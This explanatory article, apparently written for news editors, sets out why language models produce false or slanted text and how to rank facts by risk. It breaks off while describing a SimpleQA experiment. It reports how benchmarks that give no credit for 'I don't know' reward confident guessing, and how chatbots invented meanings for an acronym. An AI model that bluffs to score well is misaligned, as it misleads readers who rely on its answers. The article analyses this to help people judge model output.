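# Why language models produce false and biased text, and how to judge it when news relies on them

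## How a language model writes, and what tracking the truth would require

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by choosing among them. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions about current events, summarise articles and draft copy for newsrooms. Their prose is nearly always fluent, but its accuracy varies. Readers cannot use fluency to tell accurate passages from invented ones, because the same procedure produces both.

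### One token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most English tokens are whole words, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In another of their examples, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end.

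Suppose a model is completing an invented news sentence, "The Eastmere town council voted on Tuesday to". It gives "approve" a probability of 0.41 and "reject" 0.38, and spreads the rest over words such as "delay" and "adopt". The two leading probabilities are close because both words are good English and typical of council reports, but only one matches what happened. In a hundred drafts, about 41 would say "approve" and 38 "reject". Each later prediction builds on the word already chosen, so the model follows "reject" with "the budget, citing" and a plausible reason, or "approve" with an equally plausible vote margin.

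Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers on different days, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, which at its lowest makes the program choose the most probable token every time. All hundred drafts would then report that the council approved the budget, even if it had rejected it.

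### What training rewards

The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers feed the model a very large collection of text, have it predict each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions adjust its internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) so that the tokens actually printed there become more probable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that this process minimises as

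$$L(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

where $x$ is a text from the training distribution $p$ and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. In words, it is the model's average surprise at what is on the page.

Suppose an article in the collection says the council voted to approve its budget. With the probabilities above, the penalty at "approve" is −ln 0.41, or 0.89. If the article had said "reject" instead, the penalty would have been −ln 0.38, or 0.97. The calculation doesn't include what the council actually did, so if the reporter got the vote wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong word just as firmly as it would have pushed towards the right one. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, explains that pretraining supplies examples of fluent language without labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai and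 colleagues derive lower bounds on a pretrained model's errors that hold even for an error-free collection, so clean data would not fully solve the problem either.

Jurafsky and Martin report that open models train mainly on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's snapshots of the web, along with more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. Filters remove duplicates, boilerplate, adult content and toxic language, but a well-written false report can pass all of them. OpenAI uses public web pages, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, totalling trillions of tokens according to its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. The company does not intentionally collect pages it knows to be behind paywalls, so a subscriber-only investigation would reach its models mainly through a licensing agreement or through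 free pages that repeat the findings.

Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Trainers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people or other models compare answers, and further training makes the preferred ones more likely. In a final stage, the model is rewarded for correct answers to problems that a program can check, especially in mathematics.

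Judgements about truth can enter here, and Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the preferred answer may be false. In a training pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, on whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, the answer preferred over a bare "Yes" includes the claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Checkable rewards add an independent standard of correctness, but only for what the checker covers. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a model that has learned arithmetic against a checker still cannot establish whether today's figure is right.

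The training text also ends at some date, called the model's knowledge cut-off. Later changes in the world don't affect the weights until someone trains the model again. If an editor corrects the model in a chat, the correction applies only to that conversation unless the product stores it. Web search can give the model newer information, but it can fail in its own ways.

### Nozick's conditions

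What would a better connection to the facts look like? The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a chapter abridged from his *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), asked what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. A person who confidently calls a coin toss and wins has a true belief and no knowledge. Nozick's answer has four conditions. For a person S and a claim p:

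1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

When all four hold, S's belief "tracks the truth". The last two conditions are about situations close to the actual one, so condition 4 adds something even though p is true and S believes it. Nozick illustrates it with a newspaper case from Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed and the first editions report it, then every outlet in the country falsely denies the story. One man sees the first report but misses the denials. He meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, because he would have believed the denials, like everyone else, if he had seen them. He believes the truth only because he happened to miss them.

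When judging a source, we can consider what it asserts instead of what it believes, so we don't have to settle whether a language model believes anything. A source tracks the truth about a claim if it asserts the claim when the claim is true and would not assert it if the claim were false.

A reporter phones the Eastmere council clerk, who was in the room for the vote and tells her that the budget failed. If it had passed, the clerk would have said so, and the reporter would have written that instead. What she writes depends on the vote, provided the clerk is honest and she listens.

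If a model trained on thousands of reports of other councils' votes, but none of this one, writes "reject" and the council did reject the budget, the sentence is true. But if the council had approved the budget, the training text, weights and prompt would have been the same, so the model would still have given "reject" a probability of 0.38.

The difference affects how much an editor can learn from each account. Suppose the reporter's method yields "rejected" 98 times in 100 when the council rejected the budget and twice in 100 when it approved it. An editor who began at even odds and then read "rejected" should be 98% confident of a rejection. The model yields "reject" 38 times in 100 whether the council rejected the budget or approved it, so its output should leave the editor at even odds, however authoritative the paragraph sounds.

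Nozick's full account also holds fixed the method by which someone formed a belief. A grandmother who sees her grandson looking well knows that he is well, even if her family would have lied to her had he been ill. A model may likewise track the truth of one claim and guess at the next, so a good record on other subjects does not show whether a particular sentence came from tracking or guessing.

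The theory has serious problems as a definition of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes the best-known one. On Nozick's conditions, I can know that I have hands and know that this rules out my being a handless brain in a vat, yet fail to know that I am not one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* adds Saul Kripke's doubt that condition 3 excludes every belief that is true by luck. Neither objection matters much here, because this section uses the conditions only to catch sentences that would have read the same whatever had happened.

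Some generated sentences pass the truth-tracking test. Suppose the Eastmere vote took place years before the training cut-off and forty outlets covered it. Had the vote gone the other way, those forty articles would have been different, training would have set the model's weights differently, and the model would probably now write the opposite. Reynolds, who uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick did, calls this inherited connection "derivative answerability". Past corrections by reporters, editors and record-keepers survive in the text and constrain what the model produces. The connection holds only if those corrections moved the text towards the facts. Dense propaganda leaves equally durable traces, but party discipline or the audience's response shaped it. Reynolds expects models working from text alone to be strong where writing on a subject is plentiful and stable, and fragile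 on recent events, obscure sources and local observations, all of which are common in news.

### Why prediction picks up so much truth

Language models are right far more often than chance would predict, even though their training objective doesn't measure whether text is true. One reason is repetition. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that many documents mention, such as Einstein's birthday.

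Another is that accounts of the truth tend to agree, while mistakes vary. Suppose half the pages about a vote have the right result and the other half divide evenly among five different errors. A model that copied those frequencies would give the right result a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.1. At low temperature, it would write the right result almost every time because that result is the most common, without checking whether it is true.

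Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training adds any preference beyond this effect. He trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Smaller models showed no preference on that measure.

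When a single false rule generated all the wrong solutions, the advantage vanished at every size, with shares between 43.5% and 48.8% (the shortfall below 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter). When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions 60 to 40, the model favoured the error in 72% of pairs. Correct solutions did keep an advantage over one false rule of a different construction, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The pattern should still worry anyone who works with news, because dozens of sites may copy one agency's mistake word for word, and agreement among pages is good evidence of truth only when the pages could have disagreed.

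True statements also tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also call the Earth flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built this pattern into an artificial language and trained a one-layer model on it. The model quickly memorised the right pairings. Much later, it developed an internal separation between true and false sequences and became less confident of the right answer after a false statement. This result does not settle whether anyone can read such internal signals well enough to use them in checking.

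Because of the same habit, mistakes in a prompt make further mistakes more likely. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual one, Meta's Llama 3 8B model assigned the correct answer 4.55 times less probability than it did after two true sentences.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real news is thinner. In 2,913 news articles, events marked as certainly not having happened appeared together about twice as often as chance would predict. But a strike correctly reported as cancelled counts as such an event. The count therefore measures cancellations and denials, and reporters' errors may cluster differently.

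### Kinds of error

A model's mistakes are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements that the model presents as fact. Taken literally, this definition includes a falsehood that the model picked up from a newspaper. Kalai and colleagues mention a narrower usage that covers only statements with no basis in the training data or the prompt. The origin of a false statement matters to an editor because it determines where to look for the mistake. All the examples below are invented.

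| Error | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in the narrow sense | A report of the Eastmere vote quotes a councillor, Priya Dean, who does not exist. | The model filled a gap with typical material. |
| Copied error | The report puts the town's deficit at $40 million. It is $4 million, but a local paper misprinted it and other sites followed. | The training text or a retrieved page was wrong. |
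| Outdated fact | The report names a mayor who left office last month. | The fact changed after the cut-off. |
| Unfaithful summary | The council's press release announces that it has postponed the library's closure. The summary has the council cancelling it. | The model departed from a document it had in front of it. |
| Slant | Every sentence is accurate, but the report calls a tax rise a "raid" and quotes three opponents and no supporter. | Wording and selection favour one side. |

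The table uses two standards of correctness. Factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with the source text given to the model. A summary can meet one standard and fail the other. If a press release contains a false figure, a faithful summary repeats it. A summary that replaces it with the right figure without saying so is factual but unfaithful, and an editor may well want to know about the change. Comparing a summary with its source tests only faithfulness, so the source still needs to be checked.

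A text can pass both tests and still be slanted, since every sentence may be true and supported by the source. The slant can come from the training text without anyone intending it. Jurafsky and Martin observe that authors in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of that text, which skews what models generate towards those authors' topics and perspectives.

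## Predicting which facts a model will get wrong

An editor can often predict which of a model's statements are most likely to be false. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. According to OpenAI's preprint on hallucination, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Unlike Einstein's birthday, which many documents mention, Kalai's may not have appeared in the training text at all.

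Models get some facts wrong because those facts rarely appear in the text they learn from. They also copy errors from that text, and they have too little memory to store every detail exactly.

### Why error-free text still produces errors

If every sentence in the training data were true, a model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting training documents word for word. Pretraining rewards neither, because a model that did either would be bad at predicting text outside its training data. To predict that text well, a model has to spread probability over plausible new sentences, some of which are false.

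An invented obituary begins "Marta Holm was born on". If her birthday was not in the model's training data and nothing else in the text reveals it, the best prediction gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. When the program draws a date from these probabilities, it will still be wrong 364 times in 365.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the same conflict with a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will almost always produce falsehoods.

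### From checking statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turn this intuition into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the preprint that *Nature* published in April. They compare writing with the easier task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. A model that does badly at this task must also produce errors when it writes.

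Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Half the statements in the Is-It-Valid test come from real text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. Look up the probability it gives to a statement, and accept the statement if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

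$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of real text made up of statements above the threshold.

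The proof considers both ways of failing the test. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but if the model accepts one, it writes that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$. Each accepted false statement therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its error rate on the test.

The model can also reject true statements. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its output will also be statements below the threshold. True statements can fill only a little of that 20%, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest is false, so a 10% failure rate on the test corresponds to an error rate of nearly 20% in the model's output.

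The inequality is nearly exact in the example of Marta Holm's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

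The theorem is useful only if $\delta$ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 30% of a model's output but 40% of real text, so $\delta$ is 0.10. Raising the probabilities of all those statements by the same small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the training penalty. The penalty would initially fall at a rate equal to $\delta$ per unit of that factor. Training keeps making such improvements while they are available, so little of the gap should remain.

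OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and they matched less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on an exam differs from calibration in free text.

### Counting the facts that appear once

A model can learn rules that separate correct spelling and grammar from errors. Birthdays follow no such rules, so the model's error rate on them depends on how many its training text lacked. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them from the facts that appear exactly once. His method is now called the Good–Turing estimate.

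The singleton rate, $sr$, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, $N$. If eight examples give Einstein's birthday and two others each give a different townsperson's birthday, the rate is 2 in 10, or 20%.

Suppose each example independently concerns person $c$ with probability $p_c$. All $N$ examples miss that person with probability $(1-p_c)^N$. The expected chance that the next question concerns someone the examples missed, known as the missing mass $M$, is therefore

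$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^N$$

A person appears exactly once with probability $Np_c(1-p_c)^{N-1}$. Adding this up over everyone and dividing by $N$ gives the expected singleton rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[sr] = \sum_c p_c(1-p_c)^{N-1}$$

The two sums are almost the same, differing by at most $1/N$. Intuitively, if we remove one example from the collection at random and treat it as a new question, the remaining examples lack the answer exactly when the removed example was a singleton.

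For people the training text never mentioned, the model's verdicts cannot depend on the right date. On average it fails half the Is-It-Valid test on them, whatever it accepts or rejects. If they account for a share $M$ of questions, the overall failure rate is at least about $M/2$, and the factor of 2 in the theorem turns that into an error rate of about $M$. After an allowance for chance, Kalai and colleagues obtain a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

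$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the bound is as follows.

| | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
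| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Two valid responses against 364 wrong dates | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Allowance for chance | −1.5 | −11.8 |
| Minimum error rate | 18.0% | 7.7% |

The *Nature* version keeps the preprint's constants. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives them from a general allowance of $6\ln(3N/\gamma)/\sqrt{N}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that the bound fails. Setting $\gamma$ to 1% makes the numerator 34.2 plus $6\ln N$, and the paper rounds 34.2 up to 35. With a million examples, a calibrated model should still err on close to 20% of questions. The figure for that size is low because the allowance is cautious, and it doesn't mean that a smaller collection produces fewer errors. The supplement also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is at most 20.1% with 100 million examples and 21.2% with one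 million.

That 20% is an average over questions that vary widely in difficulty. In this idealised setting, the model remembers every birthday it has seen, including the singletons, and gets nearly all the others wrong. The singletons only help estimate how many birthdays it hasn't seen. A reporter who asks only about people missing from the training text would get a wrong date almost every time.

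Including "I don't know" in the training text doesn't solve the problem either. If writers decline to give a date 30% of the time, a calibrated model also declines 30% of the time and guesses the other 70%.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that nothing else in the text helps a model guess an unseen fact, but news is often more predictable than that. If the Eastmere council has approved its last twenty budgets, "approve" is a good guess for the next one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's original framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which gives a model almost no way to discover anything.

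They add a group of candidate statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't confirm or rule out. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. In their experiments on materials science and genomics, training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. Educated guesses are therefore more likely to be true than random ones, but a reader who sees only the finished sentence can't tell which kind of guess it is.

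The number of possible wrong answers also matters. A council vote has only one wrong result, so the second term of the bound becomes 2 and the bound is useless. A model guessing the result of an unpredictable yes-or-no vote is still wrong half the time, compared with 364 times in 365 for a date. Because guesses are right so often, there is reason to distrust a good record on yes-or-no questions.

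The bound also assumes that people ask about each fact in proportion to how often the training text mentions it. Reporters ask disproportionately about obscure people and recent events, so they should expect more errors than average.

A fact that appears on many sites may still be rare in a model's training data. Kalai and Vempala note that developers work hard to remove duplicates, so if forty sites print the same wire story about a council meeting, the model may learn from only a few copies. They also give public meeting notes as an example of text whose facts may appear nowhere else. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider can't calculate the singleton rate for a commercial model. An editor can use the theory to rank facts by risk, but not to calculate the probability of an error in any one of them.

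### Errors copied from people

Models also learn the errors in their training text. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions covered 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

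The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues had reason to expect this, since a model that imitates web text more closely also repeats more of its misconceptions. They suggested that training models on goals other than imitation would improve truthfulness more than making them larger. Developers have since added such training, and it has reduced errors of this kind. The models tested, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, came before ChatGPT, so the 58% figure doesn't show how truthful current systems are.

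Post-training probably helps less with errors that nobody has noticed. Many pages debunk a famous myth, and trainers know to look for it. When other sites copy a local paper's misprint, as with the Eastmere deficit, there may be no correction for the model to learn from. Repetition makes a model less likely to invent a fact, but if the repeated version is wrong, the model will learn the error more firmly.

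### Limited memory

The singleton theory doesn't easily explain invented book and article references. Publishers, libraries and authors' pages list the same titles many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models became notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain why a model that stores facts poorly would invent facts as well as forget them. They assume perfect training data that covers every fact in the test, which removes rarity as a cause. The model only has to give each statement a confidence score that separates a limited set of facts from a vastly larger number of plausible falsehoods. Facts such as phone numbers have no pattern, so the model must memorise them, and its memory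 is limited.

One might expect such a model to forget some facts or to become less sure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that the most economical use of memory is different. Under the usual training penalty, the best model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most falsehoods a confidence of zero, but gives the remaining share, $q$, the same high confidence as the facts. The memory it needs for each fact is

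$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}\ \text{bits}$$

Each extra bit per fact halves the share of falsehoods that a model accepts as facts. With 20 bits per fact, it accepts about one falsehood in a million, which can still be a large number. For example, there are ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers. If 10,000 of them are real identifiers, a model with 20 bits for each would also accept about ten million false ones.

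Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help this model, because it gives those false numbers exactly the same score as the real ones. More generally, a system that gives yes-or-no verdicts can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts or using more memory.

Guo and Li tested the theory on small models that had to memorise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models scored some false strings as highly as the real ones, and accepted more false strings when training put more weight on recognising real ones. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model, on 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or random identifiers. It learned faster than the models trained from scratch, but the trade-off between memory and errors stayed close to the theoretical limit.

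The theory covers only facts without a pattern, and nobody knows how much memory a commercial model uses for them. News contains many likely examples, such as case numbers, vote tallies and the exact amount of a fine. Guo and Li's account also explains why retrieval helps, since a model that is given the document doesn't need to have memorised the number.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) give further evidence that models invent what they fail to learn in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles about AI that were newer than its original training text. They compared ordinary training with differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. An automated checker judged 37.7% of the model's claims correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after training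 with the strictest privacy setting tried in this experiment. A fact had to appear several times before a privately trained model learned it, and the models filled the gaps with false details.

### Fewer errors through deliberate miscalibration

The singleton bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, so a less calibrated model could make fewer errors. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this idea in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, beginning with very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the one before it. As the share of singletons in the training data rose from zero to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about zero to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so an error rate below the singleton rate is consistent with the bound.

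Next, the researchers fine-tuned language models on invented biographies and deliberately made some overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. With a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% in the small model T5-Small. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though ordinary training would have kept improving it.

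The results were weaker for two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repetition late in training increased their false statements, and repetition early in training reduced them by 8–10%.

Miao and Kearns think the method works because the model becomes more likely to produce facts it has learned well and less likely to produce ones it hasn't. Some of the gain therefore comes from producing a narrower range of facts. They warn that a model might start bringing up the repeated facts everywhere. In a model used for news, whoever chose those facts would also influence what it writes about.

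### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a technique called diagonalisation. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. The paper extends the construction so that every model fails on infinitely many questions, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents that result again.

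The argument is sound, but it defines the right answers specifically so that the models will fail. It doesn't show how often anyone would ask the questions they fail on. A model that failed on every billionth question in an endless list would fail infinitely often, but still rarely. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the proof but argues that the failures can be made very rare.

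Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about rates, so it matters more in practice, but it assumes a calibrated model. They say it does not make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's preprint gives the counterexample of a program that answers using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never states a falsehood. The bound doesn't constrain it because it is badly calibrated, saying "I don't know" far more often than real text does.

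Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that gives any probability at all to statements outside its training data almost certainly hallucinates at least some of the time. If there are a thousand unseen statements for every fact, the probability that it does so is at least 99.9%. The result assumes that a model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, an assumption that Uzunoglu and colleagues criticise. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination while still letting the model say new things.

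The database program passes their test because it only repeats what it already holds, but it leaves most questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that in some areas of mathematics, any program that avoids false answers must leave some answerable questions unanswered. In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, for example, no program can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often real systems err.

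So the strong claim holds for calibrated base models when the facts are missing from their training text, but not for systems that can abstain. Assistants could abstain more than they do, but they get no credit for it on common tests. In news work, a model that answered only from memory and never guessed would have to decline many questions, because much of what reporters want to know isn't in its training text.

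### Ranking news facts by risk

The ranking below runs from lowest to highest risk. It is a judgement based on the causes above, not on measured error rates, and it applies to a model answering from memory. Web search can supply same-day news, but it has its own errors.

| Kind of fact | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and often repeated | The year the Berlin Wall fell | A widespread misconception |
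| Patterned | The weekday of a given date, or whether vote shares add up to 100% | A slip in applying the rule |
| Local or rare | How one councillor voted in 2019 | The training text may never have mentioned it |
| Exact quotations and figures | The wording of a minister's apology, or a company's loss to the nearest dollar | The model may know the gist but not the detail |
| Events after the cut-off | Last night's council vote | The training text cannot contain it |

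Models are less likely to get patterned facts wrong because they can learn the rule, but this depends on the model being suited to the task. In the preprint's tests, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text as tokens instead of letters, which makes spelling hard for them. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. An editor can check most patterned facts by working them out again.

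Exact details are riskier than rare facts because a model can get them wrong even in a widely covered story. A thousand articles may report that a minister apologised, but only a few may quote the full sentence. Famous quotations are safer, unless the popular version is a misquotation.

A sentence often contains several kinds of fact. "The mayor, elected in 2021, said on Tuesday that the deficit had reached $4.2 million" includes an election date, a remark, a day and a figure, and each needs its own check. Each added detail also makes it more likely that something is wrong. If a paragraph contains five independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%.

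An editor can't look up how often a fact appeared in the training text, but a web search limited to dates before the model's training cut-off gives a rough idea. Many pages with independent reporting suggest that the model had a good chance to learn the fact. If the search finds one page or none, the editor should treat the model's version as a guess until a source confirms it.

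## Why models guess, and how to make them say they do not know

The errors in that ranking would mislead fewer people if models declined to answer when they were unsure. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. The answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None searched the web or said that it didn't know.

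Pretraining explains why a base model guesses, but these models were finished assistants. Post-training can break the link between calibration and error by teaching a model to decline to answer, and developers want it to do this. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues think confident guessing survives because most of the tests developers use to compare models reward it.

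### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose such a test asks for Marta Holm's birthday, which the model doesn't know. A guess has one chance in 365 of earning the point. On a thousand questions like this, a model that always guesses gets about three right and 997 wrong, yet it ranks above a model that always declines and makes no errors.

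If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining to answer earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that a test-taker always has a guess with $p$ above zero. Some answer must count as correct and the list of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has a chance of being right.

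This kind of grading also favours false precision. OpenAI's preprint contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A test that accepts only an exact date gives the vague answer no points, even when it is true.

Developers use test scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods, so they can end up choosing a version that guesses over one that declines to answer. Rewarding correct answers directly during post-training also favors guessing, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does.

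The preprint examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards to see how common this grading is. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions; and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software.

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations can score 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a false answer. Language models also grade several of the other tests and occasionally mark wrong answers as right, which slightly increases the advantage of bluffing.

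The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Some of the ten tests have little to do with facts. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas. Other tests reward a model for saying it can't tell. In one bias benchmark, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and is asked which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But that benchmark appears on a separate safety leaderboard, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the main ones.

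### Putting a price on errors

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as India's engineering entrance exam does and the American SAT once did. OpenAI's preprint proposes doing the same for models and stating the rule in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold, $t$, and tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points.

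This penalty makes the stated threshold the right place to stop guessing. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its average score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3. (The preprint mistakenly gives 2, which would lower the break-even point to two-thirds.) If the model is 60% confident in an answer, giving it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, on average, so the model should withhold it. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer would average 0.6.

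| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Choosing a threshold means deciding how bad an error would be. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. In a newsroom, wrongly guessing the name of a councillor's old school is embarrassing, but wrongly stating that the councillor has a fraud conviction could ruin them. An editor who thinks one such error cancels out the benefit of 99 correct answers needs a threshold of 0.99.

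Other researchers had penalised errors before, but usually without stating the penalty in the question. A model can't adapt to a penalty it isn't given, so a model cautious enough to do well on strict tests loses marks on lenient ones, and vice versa. When the question states the penalty, one model can do well on both by guessing more when the penalty is small. Its decisions to answer or decline have to follow its real chance of being right, though it doesn't have to state that chance as a percentage.

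### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure. One is about the years in which the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

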